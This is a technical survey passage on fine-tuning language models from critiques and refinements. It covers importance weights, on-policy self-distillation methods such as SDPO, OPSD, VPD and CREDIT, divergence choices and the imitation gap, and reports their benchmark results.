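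Keeping only the numerator can look like a good approximation at first. If we weight whole outputs this way in the four-output example, B initially makes up 80% of the weighted refinements, close to its 75% share under the policy-anchored target. But the weight changes along with the policy, and the updates follow the gradient of

Σ q(x1|c) R(x1,c) π(x1|c)

This sum is largest when the policy outputs only D, the reviser's most common correct answer. Without the denominator, an answer's frequency among the refinements acts like an additional reward.

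Yan and colleagues ran into a different problem. The policy quickly learned the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's solutions that it already found likely, and neglected the unlikely ones, which may contain the skills it lacks. Its outputs became less varied much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. They therefore replaced the policy's probability p for a token by p/(p + 0.1), a step they call policy shaping. This multiplies the update for log p by

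0.1p / (p + 0.1)²

where the plain version would multiply it by p. A token with a probability of 1% now has a multiplier of 0.083, and one with a probability of 90% has 0.090. In the plain version, the second multiplier would be 90 times the first. The largest multiplier goes to tokens with a probability of 10%.

Shaping thus deliberately departs from the policy gradient to favor outputs that the policy seldom writes. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY scored on average 6.4 points higher than earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics benchmarks. It also trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems where ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Part of the gain presumably comes from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which the earlier methods did not use. Yan and colleagues prove that the weighted updates converge if the weights stay within fixed bounds, but convergence does not guarantee that the policy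 reaches the intended target.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies weight shaping to critique-guided refinements. When the policy revises its own drafts, the argument about different tokens no longer applies, because one model supplies both probabilities in the importance weight. There is still a reason to shape the weights, because correct weights would suppress exactly the refinements that critiques made possible.

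### Sampling from the target without averaging weights

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses the weights to decide which examples to keep. For each prompt, the developer stores one refinement with weight w and generates a new one with weight w′. The new one replaces the old with probability w′/w, or always if w′ is larger. If the support condition holds, the stored refinement eventually behaves like a sample from the target, and the developer can fine-tune on it without weighting it.

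The method also works with conditional weights, but unequal weights remain a problem. In the four-output example with the policy-anchored target, a proposed D replaces a stored B only once in 90 times. On long texts, a refinement with an unusually large weight could stay stored throughout training.

TRICE (2023) uses MCMC to sample from a posterior, the distribution of the policy's outputs given that they are right. The simplest proposals are the policy's own first answers. All right answers then have the same weight, so each new one replaces the stored one, while wrong answers are rejected. A prompt with a stored right answer stays in the training set even when later attempts fail. But these proposals don't use critiques, and if the policy never solves a prompt, the chain has no right answer to start from unless a hint or a critique supplies one.

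## Does it help to train on the model's own outputs instead of refinements?

On-policy self-distillation avoids missing importance weights by training on the policy's own draft and using the critique only to grade the draft's tokens. In the most direct comparison, a code model trained this way scored six points higher than one fine-tuned on refinements. But the grades come from a model that is given the critique, so the policy still moves towards the reviser's behaviour.

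### Grading the draft instead of rewriting it

The policy first writes an output x from the prompt alone. The developers then obtain feedback f on x, such as a critique, an error message or a correct solution. A feedback-conditioned policy, called the teacher and usually a copy of the same model, reads x with f in its prompt. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in x, without generating any text itself. The policy does the same without f, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

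Let s be the part of x before a given position. The loss that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, propose is

Σ KL(π(·|c,s) ‖ π(·|c,f,s)), summed over all positions in x

where the dot stands for the next token. They hold the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, because the loss could otherwise fall if the teacher learned to ignore f. The gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, with a separate advantage for each possible next token v:

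log [π(v|c,f,s) / π(v|c,s)]

A token gains probability if its advantage is high compared with the alternatives at that position. In GRPO, by contrast, every token of an answer has the same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes the faulty MBPP program again. The teacher may give the sort about the same probability as the policy does. For the next line, the policy might give 80% to returning the sum and 5% to removing non-positive numbers, while the teacher, which is given the critique, gives 10% and 70%. The advantages are then −2.1 and +2.6, so the update concentrates on where the program goes wrong. Grading takes a single pass through the model, which is much faster than writing a refinement.

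### Which bias disappears and which stays?

The training texts now come from the policy, so they need no importance weights. They also cover situations that the policy's own outputs create, such as a program that sorts before removing the negative numbers.

However, training on the model's own outputs has nearly the same target policy as training on refinements. For a given prompt and critique, the loss is zero only if the policy gives the same probabilities as the teacher. In the four-output example, the teacher writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60. A policy that matched it would keep the reviser's preference for D, writing it 60% of the time, and would write the wrong answer A 10% of the time because no filter removes wrong outputs. Fine-tuning on filtered refinements gives 67% for D and 0% for A.

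The advantages are −1.8 for A, −0.4 for B, +0.1 for C and +4.1 for D. B is correct but has a negative advantage, because the teacher writes it less often than the policy does. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that such advantages are "inherently biased" as estimates of what would raise the expected reward, and compare this with other reinforcement learning methods that accept bias to reduce noise.

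The advantages summed over an output equal log [π(x|c,f)/π(x|c)]. If the teacher has the same context as the reviser, this is log(1/w), where w is the missing conditional importance weight. Importance weighting reduces the influence of outputs that the critique made more likely, whereas self-distillation treats that increase in likelihood as a reward.

### Results with error messages

Hübotter and colleagues tested their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), with Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The teacher received error messages and failed tests, along with a correct program if the policy had written one for the same problem. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the policy on the teacher's programs that passed, citing Scheurer and colleagues for this approach.

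| Training | LiveCodeBench | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct programs | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4% |

With SDPO, the model learned the most and its scores fell the least on the other tests, which covered instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. SDPO also needed half as many generated texts as the fine-tuning.

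The two methods differ in more than the source of their training text, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Fine-tuning used a teacher frozen at the start, but SDPO also reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher, so this difference explains little. Two other differences may matter more. Fine-tuning gets nothing from problems the teacher fails to solve, while SDPO learns from every attempt. SDPO also compares about 100 likely tokens at each position, and it did worse with only one. The study did not test training the policy to match the teacher's full probabilities on text the teacher had written.

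The scores come from the same 131 problems that the policies trained on, and half of the tests used for scoring also supplied feedback during training. The scores therefore measure how well a policy learned these problems, not how well it would do on new ones.

For science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues did test on new questions. They had no error messages, so they gave the teacher a correct answer from the policy's other attempts. Over ten combinations of model and subject, SDPO averaged about 70% after five hours, compared with 67% for GRPO. The two chemistry combinations account for roughly nine tenths of the difference, and the average gain in the other eight is 0.4 points.

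Several results fit the idea that the teacher's tendencies carry over to the policy. When the teacher's prompt also contained the policy's failed program, the teacher produced the same test result as that program 30% of the time, up from 10%. The trained policy became less varied, and its accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 44.5%. With a teacher that followed the policy's parameters exactly, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, perhaps because each round amplified the teacher's tendencies, as happens when a policy in the four-output example revises its own drafts. The best teacher, at 50.6%, stayed close to the original model.

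The method also requires a model that can use feedback. SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO on small Qwen3 models and did worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Results with worked solutions

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) at about the same time. Their teacher is given a reference solution to each mathematics problem and keeps the original model's weights throughout training. The policy generates one attempt per problem, cut off after 1,024 tokens, while GRPO needs eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three competitions.

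| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly beats GRPO only for the smallest model. For the other two, it leads by about one point at its best checkpoint and falls slightly behind at step 100. Fine-tuning on the solutions lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which shortened the policy's reasoning. A stronger model wrote these solutions, so the comparison is weak evidence about refinements in the policy's own style.

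Even when the policy wrote the text, style dominated the updates, because the teacher and policy disagreed more about connecting words than about numbers and operators. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped how much any single token could contribute, which prevented accuracy from collapsing.

Lengthening the attempts to 4,096 tokens did not consistently improve results. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests why, although it uses a separate, larger teacher without critiques. As the student's text gets longer, it becomes less like what the teacher would have written, and the teacher can reach a correct answer from it less often. Training on the first 30% of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% achieved almost nothing. On-policy training thus moves part of the mismatch from the policy to the teacher, which has to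 grade unfamiliar text.

The proposed remedy reintroduces importance weights. Each token's weight depends on the teacher's probability for the preceding text divided by the student's. This ratio was too unstable in practice. Raising it to a power of 0.1 still damaged training, and a power of 0.01 performed about as well as training without weights. The final version uses a different weight, which falls from one to zero as disagreement accumulates. With Qwen3-4B as the student, it raised accuracy on AIME25, the following year's edition of AIME24, from 48.0% to 49.7%.

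### What forward and reverse KL average over

SDPO's formula uses the reverse KL divergence, and OPSD's uses the forward one. In both, the policy generates the text so far, but the formulas differ in whose probabilities weight the possible next tokens.

| Method | Text so far | Next tokens weighted by |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refinements | feedback-conditioned policy | feedback-conditioned policy |
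| Self-distillation, forward KL | policy | feedback-conditioned policy |
| Self-distillation, reverse KL | policy | policy |

If the policy can match the teacher exactly, minimizing either divergence leads it there, but the updates along the way differ. We can treat the four outputs as four possible tokens, where the model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. The first update changes these scores in the following proportions.

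| Output | Policy | Teacher | Change, forward KL | Change, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | +0.22 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.60 | +0.59 | +0.05 |

Forward KL directly raises the probability of D. Reverse KL first raises the probability of B, the right answer that the policy already writes most often, and barely changes the probability of D. If training stops early, reverse KL leaves the policy closer to its old proportions. This limits the bias, but it also makes reverse KL slow to teach outputs that the policy hardly ever produces.

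Forward and reverse KL also differ when several critiques are possible after the same beginning. The policy isn't given the critique, so it must use the same next-token probabilities for all of them. The ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities minimises forward KL, while their geometric average, rescaled to add up to one, minimises reverse KL. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to token u, 1% to v and 39% to g under one critique, and an equally common critique swaps the probabilities of u and v. Forward KL then gives u and v about 30% each and g 39%. Reverse KL gives them 14% each and g 72%, because it favours a token that is likely under both critiques.

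Zhao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on AIME25 with Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 36.7% before training. Forward KL reached 43.9% after 50 steps and fell to 41.1% after 100, while reverse KL reached 37.5% and fell to 35.0%. The gap of about six points is only about two of the competition's 30 questions, but the result fits the example. For stability, Hübotter and colleagues chose a third option, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. It ended at 39.0% in Zhao and colleagues' test.

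### Training the teacher as well

If the remaining bias comes from the teacher, one solution is to train the teacher towards a better target. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, do this with expectation-maximisation, the method that Scheurer and colleagues used in their second derivation of ILF. The target is the policy-anchored one:

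p\*(x|c) = π(x|c) exp(βR(x,c)) / Z, with Z = Σ π(x|c) exp(βR(x,c))

Since nobody can compute Z, Li and colleagues treat the feedback-conditioned teacher as an approximation to p\*. For any distribution q over outputs, inserting the definition of p\* into the divergence gives

KL(q‖p\*) = KL(q‖π) − β E_q[R] + log Z

Rearranging this gives

log Z = F(q) + KL(q‖p\*), with F(q) = β E_q[R] − KL(q‖π)

Z does not depend on q, so raising F by some amount lowers the divergence from p\* by the same amount. To raise F, the teacher has to get a higher reward or stay closer to the policy.

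The four-output example shows why an untrained teacher may not be good enough. With β = 3, log Z is 2.16. The policy has F = 1.20, so its divergence from the target is 0.96. Reading the critique makes the teacher right 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the policy, but also makes it write D far too often. As a result, the teacher has F = 0.49 and a larger divergence of 1.66. The target is right 93% of the time and writes D only 2% of the time. Copying the untrained teacher would move the policy away from the target unless β were above about 4.4.

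SDPO and OPSD have no step that corrects this. Their teachers may change along with the policy, but no part of the loss trains them to use feedback. Variational Policy Distillation (VPD) alternates between two updates:

- In the E-step, it trains the teacher to distinguish right from wrong answers. Each answer's score is proportional to log [q(x|c,f)/π(x|c)], where q is the teacher, and the update raises the scores of right answers and lowers those of wrong ones.
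- In the M-step, it trains the policy to match the updated teacher on the policy's own outputs, as in SDPO.

A perfect E-step would remove the bias. The teacher would equal p\*, which does not depend on the critique, and matching it would be the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The actual E-step is only approximate. Under p\*, the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the policy is the same for all correct answers to a prompt, but the classification loss does not enforce this. Each critique also belongs to a single answer, so the training data never show how the teacher should divide its probability among several correct answers after the same critique.

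The link between the two updates is loose as well. The policy's divergence from the target splits into two parts:

KL(π‖p\*) = KL(π‖q) + E_π[log (q/p\*)]

The M-step reduces the first part but may increase the second, because the second is also an average over the policy's outputs. Li and colleagues argue that the E-step keeps the second part small. This is true if the teacher gets very close to p\*, but a partial improvement in the teacher does not guarantee it.

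They also update the target by replacing the original policy with the current one. If each update were exact, k rounds would produce a distribution proportional to π₀(x|c) exp(kβR), where π₀ is the original policy. The reward counts for more each round, but answers with equal reward keep their original proportions.

The teacher and the policy share parameters, so the E-step also changes the policy slightly, and the outputs already sampled become off-policy. Li and colleagues did not correct for this with importance weights, and they report no measurable loss. Such weights should stay close to one, as in *Skill-SD*.

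### Where does VPD help?

The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench, where the feedback is error messages, and average accuracy on four sciences, where the feedback is a correct answer from the policy's other attempts.

| Task and model | Untrained | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Sciences, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 74.3% |
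| Sciences, Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Sciences, OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 27.7% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

VPD scores highest throughout, and during code training its teacher became better at distinguishing right from wrong programs while SDPO's became worse. VPD also beat SDPO when the model wrote its own critiques, by 78.1% to 74.9% on the sciences with Qwen3-8B. But the gains depend on how often the teacher is updated. The main experiments update it once for every five policy updates. With Qwen3-1.7B, updating it once for every policy update gives 70.2%, and once for every ten gives 69.3%, both about the same as GRPO. The teacher updates also make training 30% to 55% slower.

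GRPO also seems to have been a weak baseline in the original SDPO experiment. SDPO's lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench was 7.6 points in Hübotter and colleagues' runs but is only 1.7 in this table, mainly because GRPO scores higher.

Li and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning works better in two settings. The first is training a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SDPO's accuracy fell almost to zero, and VPD delayed the decline but still ended below GRPO. Li and colleagues suspect that a base model cannot interpret the feedback in its prompt, so the teacher's probabilities are of little use.

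The second is difficult mathematics. SDPO collapsed, VPD collapsed later, and GRPO reached 83.8% on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a derivation fails if any step is wrong, and that following an imprecise teacher token by token reduces the policy's exploration of other routes. Mathematics alone cannot explain the collapses, since OPSD improved accuracy on competition problems. OPSD used a frozen teacher, capped each token's contribution and trained for only 100 steps, any of which may have prevented a collapse. A teacher's outputs may also depend on information that the policy does not have, which is a separate cause of failure.

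### What does the token reward measure?

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, keep the teacher as it is and correct its grades. They start from the sum of the token advantages, log [π(x|c,f)/π(x|c)]. Suppose there is a joint distribution P of answers and feedback such that the policy's probabilities with and without f are both conditional probabilities under P. Bayes' rule then gives

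log [π(x|c,f)/π(x|c)] = log [P(f|c,x)/P(f|c)]

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the feedback. It measures how much more probable the feedback becomes once the answer is known. Each token's advantage is the change in log P(f) when that token is added, and these changes sum to the pointwise mutual information.

P describes what the model's two sets of probabilities would imply if they were consistent. It cannot be the process that produces the critiques, because a program that divides by zero makes an error message about division by zero more likely, yet a good teacher model conditioned on that message gives the program a lower probability. This interpretation of P is easier to accept when f is a correct answer than when it is a complaint.

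Shen and colleagues tested one consequence of the assumption on multiple-choice questions: the policy's probabilities for the four letters should be a mixture of the teacher's probabilities after four hints, each naming a different letter as correct. This held almost exactly for all 100 questions with Qwen3-8B and for 80 of 100 with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The test is weak because a hint usually makes the model nearly certain of the letter it names, and nearly any distribution over four letters is a mixture of four distributions that each strongly favor a different letter. The test also covers only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, as they acknowledge.

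### Removing the generic part

An answer can help predict the feedback for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In one coding example, an import statement and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" had advantages about as high as those of the words that named the algorithm. If many correct solutions contain such phrases, showing the model a correct solution makes them more likely whatever the problem is.

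Shen and colleagues measure this generic part by replacing the prompt c with an unrelated prompt c′ while leaving the answer and the feedback unchanged. A token that the teacher still finds likely owes little to the actual problem. Their method, CREDIT, subtracts a fraction λ of this log-probability from each token's advantage:

log [π(v|c,f,s) / π(v|c,s)] − λ log π(v|c′,f,s)

Under the same assumption, the sum over an answer is

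pmi(x;f|c) − λ pmi(x;f|c′) + λ [−log π(x|c′)]

averaged over unrelated prompts, where pmi stands for pointwise mutual information. The second term removes information about the feedback that the answer would carry under any prompt. The third rewards answers that would be unlikely for other prompts. On its own, this term would also reward nonsense and unnecessary length, so λ has to stay small. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and larger ones lowered accuracy.

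With λ = 0.1 and one unrelated prompt per answer, CREDIT added about 1% to the training time. Across four sciences and a tool-use test, CREDIT averaged 67.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 66.0% for SDPO and 58.4% for GRPO. With OLMo, the averages were 68.2%, 63.8% and 54.6%, respectively. More than half of the OLMo gain over SDPO comes from biology, where the score rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, but each of those scores has a margin of error of over 11 points. On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.8%, a gain of about two problems. CREDIT's correction probably helps a little, but SDPO achieves most of the improvement over GRPO without it.

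CREDIT does not correct every bias of the teacher. In the four-output example, the teacher may favor D for reasons specific to the prompt. CREDIT subtracts only what the teacher would favor for other prompts, so this preference remains.

### Critiques that follow the policy's own steps

Developers can also change the teacher's input. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with two kinds of feedback. One teacher received a reference solution, as in OPSD, and the other received a critique by a larger model, QwQ-32B, based on both the policy's attempt and the reference solution. QwQ-32B was told to copy the attempt's correct steps word for word and repair the wrong ones with as little change as possible.

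| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer | At least one of 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Teacher with reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Teacher with step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Giving the teacher the critique led to average accuracy 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than giving it the reference solution. Kara and Ersoy attribute this to the advantages the teacher gave individual tokens. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the model's attempt or uses different notation, so a teacher given one assigned negative advantages to nearly every token, even in an entirely correct attempt. With the critique, the teacher assigned positive advantages to correct steps and sharply negative ones just after an error. When an attempt was so poor that the critic had to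 write a complete new solution, the advantages were much like those from a reference solution.

The critique therefore makes the teacher resemble the ideal reviser, which repairs failures and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of the policy's outputs unchanged. A reference solution also corrects errors, but it pushes the policy to write like the solution's author as well.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The test set has only 30 problems, so a difference of 5.27 points amounts to fewer than two problems. Kara and Ersoy also used these problems to choose the best checkpoint for each method on each measure. By the end of training, the gap between the self-distilled models and GRPO had shrunk to about eight points. Kara and Ersoy had also selected problems that the policy seldom solved but the critic could, which favours methods with access to a critic or a solution.

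The positive advantages also seem to depend on the critic repeating the step. When the critic only wrote that a step was correct, without repeating it, the teacher gave that step negative advantages. Kara and Ersoy suspect that repeating the step activates attention heads that copy earlier text. If so, the teacher is rewarding words that appear in its prompt, and if the critic repeated a wrong step and called it correct, the teacher would probably reward the mistake.

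## What happens when a refinement depends on something only the critique reveals?

A policy may fail to write a refinement without the critique for three reasons. It may be able to write the refinement but rarely do so, it may lack the skill, or the prompt may lack a fact that the critique supplied. Training can fix the first two problems. If the fact is missing, training on the refinement teaches the policy to write as though the prompt had included that fact.

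### Rare, difficult or missing from the prompt

The repaired MBPP program is probably just a rare output, since the prompt already asks for positive numbers. Repeated failures do not prove that a policy can't write something, because a one-in-a-thousand output fails to appear in 30 attempts 97% of the time.

A policy lacks the skill if it hardly ever succeeds even though the prompt contains everything it needs. Training can help because the same skill works on other prompts. Llama, for example, almost never solved the Binary Matrix puzzles until self-distillation on refinements taught it to. *ViCuR* (2026), which studies models that read images, calls a hint recoverable if it is a function of the prompt, such as a description of a detail in the picture. A teacher given such a hint has no information that the policy could not in principle work out. The detail may still be hard for the policy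 to extract, but it can learn to do so.

Even a highly skilled model cannot work out some facts about the user that the prompt leaves out. If the prompt does not say which version of a program the user has installed, two users can send the same prompt and need different answers, and the model cannot tell which answer each user needs.

Facts about the world fall in between. The birth date of a little-known poet is not in the prompt, but it is the same for everyone who asks, so a policy can memorise it during training. Memorising one poet's birth date does not help the policy give another's.

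*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation for mathematics, takes a similar distinction from robotics. Giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs it will have when deployed. In one of the review's examples, a driving agent that has the exact layout of the scene teaches one that has only a camera. This works because the second agent can recover the layout from the image.

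### The best policy is an average

The limit on what training can achieve follows from a short calculation. Fix a prompt c, and let the draft x0 and critique f vary. After each pair, the feedback-conditioned policy has its own distribution over refinements. The policy has only one distribution, π(·|c), and training tries to bring it close to all the others at once. The average forward KL divergence is

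E[KL(π(·|c,x0,f) ‖ π(·|c))] = I(x1; x0,f | c) + KL(q(·|c) ‖ π(·|c))

where q(x1|c) is again the distribution of refinements averaged over drafts and critiques. *PAST* (2026) proves the identity by inserting the average into the log-ratio:

log [π(x1|c,x0,f) / π(x1|c)] = log [π(x1|c,x0,f) / q(x1|c)] + log [q(x1|c) / π(x1|c)]

The average of the first term on the right is, by definition, the mutual information I between the refinement and the feedback, given the prompt. It measures how much the draft and critique reduce uncertainty about the refinement. The average of the second term is the divergence of the policy from q.

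Training can change only the second term, which is zero when the policy equals q(x1|c). The best policy is therefore the average of the feedback-conditioned distributions. Unweighted fine-tuning reaches the same distribution if no filter removes refinements. The mutual information remains however large the model or dataset is. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for each token in on-policy self-distillation. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the identity describes the forward KL divergence without clipping.

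The training loss can fall below this limit if each prompt comes with only one critique, because a large model can memorise which answer goes with which prompt. Memorising these answers gives the policy no way to find the missing fact for a new prompt.

The remaining loss does not measure harm. Suppose three programs solve an exercise, and each critique recommends one of them at random. If the reviser always follows the recommendation, the remaining loss is the mutual information between critique and revision, which is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. But a policy that picks any of the three programs without seeing the critique is still always right. Harm arises only if an answer that suits one critique would be wrong under another.

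### A question about two software versions

Suppose users ask how to export a file from a program, and the command differs between versions 1 and 2. Half the users have version 1 and half have version 2, but they don't say which in their prompts. The untrained policy asks for the version 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. A critique then includes the user's version, and the refinement gives the command for that version 95% of the time and the other command 5% of the time.

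Across all users, half of the refinements give the command for version 1, half give the command for version 2, and none contains a question. A policy that learns this average does the same.

| First answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the version | 80% | 0% |
| Gives the right command | 10% | 50% |
| Gives the wrong command | 10% | 50% |

The policy's choice between two equally likely commands has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Once the critique has named the version, the reviser's choice has an entropy of 0.20 nats. The difference of 0.49 nats is the mutual information between the critique and the command, and it equals the loss that training cannot remove.

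On a test that counts the policy's questions to users as failures, training raises accuracy from 10% to 50%, but it also raises confident errors by the same 40 percentage points. If users answer the questions and the policy then does as well as the reviser, the untrained policy gives the right command 86% of the time, so training has made the policy much less useful.

Neither a filter nor importance weights would prevent this. Running each command on the user's machine would remove the 5% of refinements with the wrong command, but the rest would still be split equally between the versions. The policy-anchored weight usually suppresses outputs that only a critique makes likely. Here the untrained policy writes both commands equally often, so normalised weights don't favour either one, and no weighting can add a question that none of the refinements contain.

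Reinforcement learning would also teach the policy to guess if the reward were 1 for the right command and 0 for everything else, since guessing would earn 0.5 on average and asking would earn 0. To make asking the better choice, developers would have to reward a question with more than 0.5, or subtract more than 1 for a wrong command.

The training can still be useful. If 80% of the users have version 2, the refinements reflect this, and the policy learns to give the command for version 2 in 77% of its answers. It is then right 66% of the time, compared with 80% if it always gave that command. The remaining loss falls to 0.34 nats.

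The choice of divergence matters if the teacher still gives some probability to asking a question. Suppose it gives 94% to the command for the named version, 1% to the other command and 5% to the question. A policy that minimises forward KL produces the question 5% of the time, while minimising reverse KL raises this to about 20%, because the question is the only response with a reasonable probability under both critiques.

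After training on the refinements, the policy is still uncertain, but its answers no longer express that uncertainty. A user who gets one answer sees only an unhedged statement, even though ten sampled answers would contradict each other.

### Experts who know more than their imitators

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning studied this problem before it came up in language models, and call it the imitation gap. According to Robert and Qader's summary, Weihs and colleagues (2021) showed that a student that imitates a teacher averages over whatever the teacher knows and the student doesn't, which can provably lead to poor policies.

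*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a variant of a classic one. An agent chooses between two doors. Opening the one with gold behind it gains 10 points, and opening the one with a tiger behind it loses 100. The agent can first listen to find out where the tiger is, which loses 1 point. The expert already knows, so it always opens the right door and never listens. An imitator that does not know sees the expert open each door half the time and copies that. It loses 45 points on average, whereas an agent that listens first gains 9, ignoring the small discount for delay.

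Listening corresponds to asking for the version. An expert that already knows the fact the imitator lacks has no reason to look for it, so its demonstrations omit the search, which the imitator most needs to learn.

Vuorio and colleagues first infer from the expert's demonstrations which outcomes are valuable, instead of copying the expert's actions. The demonstrations contain no listening, so the designer has to estimate the penalty for it. Vuorio and colleagues then compute the best policy for an agent that does not know where the tiger is. The equivalent for language models would be to use a critique as evidence about what makes an answer good, without training the model to reproduce the refinement.

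Warrington and colleagues (2021) changed the expert instead, training it to maximise the reward of the policy that imitates it. VPD also trains its teacher, but that training does not penalise answers that the policy could not justify from the prompt.

Walsman and colleagues (2023) call an expert "impossibly good" if it uses extra information to earn more reward than any policy could without that information. They give conditions under which a learner can still find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. When those conditions don't hold, their method also uses rewards. The reviser in the software example is impossibly good because it is right 95% of the time, while no policy can exceed 50% without asking.

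### Answers that cite a solution nobody supplied

Yang and colleagues found an obvious symptom of the gap in a model trained by on-policy self-distillation. They asked it whether a sample mean was within $1 of a population mean, with no reference solution in the prompt. Only the teacher had received one, during training. The model still assumed that the sample contained nine prices because "the reference solution" used nine values, and then doubted its own calculation because the reference solution's answer was "No".

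Such citations became more frequent over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between the policy and its teacher dropped briefly and then stopped falling, as one would expect if the remaining loss were mostly mutual information.

Yang and colleagues explain the decline by splitting each update into two parts. One moves the policy towards the average teacher, and the other depends on the particular solution in the teacher's prompt. The second part averages to zero over solutions, but it does not shrink as the policy approaches the average teacher. They argue that when training uses small batches, these deviations accumulate until the policy has stored links between prompts and solutions.

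The proof shows that the deviations exist, but not that they build up in this way. Noise that averages to zero is normal in training. A simpler explanation for the citations is that a model with a reference solution in its prompt is more likely to write "the reference solution", whatever the solution contains. The average teacher therefore writes the phrase too, and so would a policy that matched it perfectly.

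*DAPD* (2026) tested whether unequal information is the cause. In the training objective, it replaced the student's ordinary distribution with one conditioned on the complete text being predicted, giving the student's side as much information as the teacher's. This reduced what the paper calls "privilege illusion" and preserved performance.

Yang and colleagues propose RLSD, a method in which the reward determines the direction of each update. As in GRPO, every token of a right answer gains probability and every token of a wrong answer loses it. The teacher affects only the size of the change. If the reference information makes a token more likely, its probability rises more in a right answer and falls less in a wrong one. The weight for each token stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

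Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, averaged 51.5% accuracy over five benchmarks before training, 52.5% after training with OPSD, 52.7% with SDPO, 53.9% with GRPO and 56.2% with RLSD. It is unclear how much of RLSD's lead over GRPO comes from the teacher, because under the listed settings the teacher's weights start with a share of one half and change a token's update by at most 10%. That share falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which RLSD is the same as GRPO. Following the reward would also not fix the software example, where the reward itself may favour guessing.

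Not every study finds leakage in the finished policy. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) searched for words such as "secret", "hint" and "privileged information". These words became more common during training in texts written with the extra information in the prompt, but not meaningfully more common when the policy answered without it. A penalty for using them lowered their frequency somewhat and did not affect performance.

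However, a word search finds only explicit citations of the critique. It would miss an answer that gives the command for version 2 without saying why. Likewise, Song and colleagues' instruction to the reviser not to mention the critique prevents such citations but still allows a guess about the version.

### When the policy stops doubting itself

In mathematics, the equivalent of listening at the door is trying an idea, doubting it and checking it. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much less a model does this when it has the solution. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, and 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. They counted uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

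| Extra information in the prompt | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning part | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

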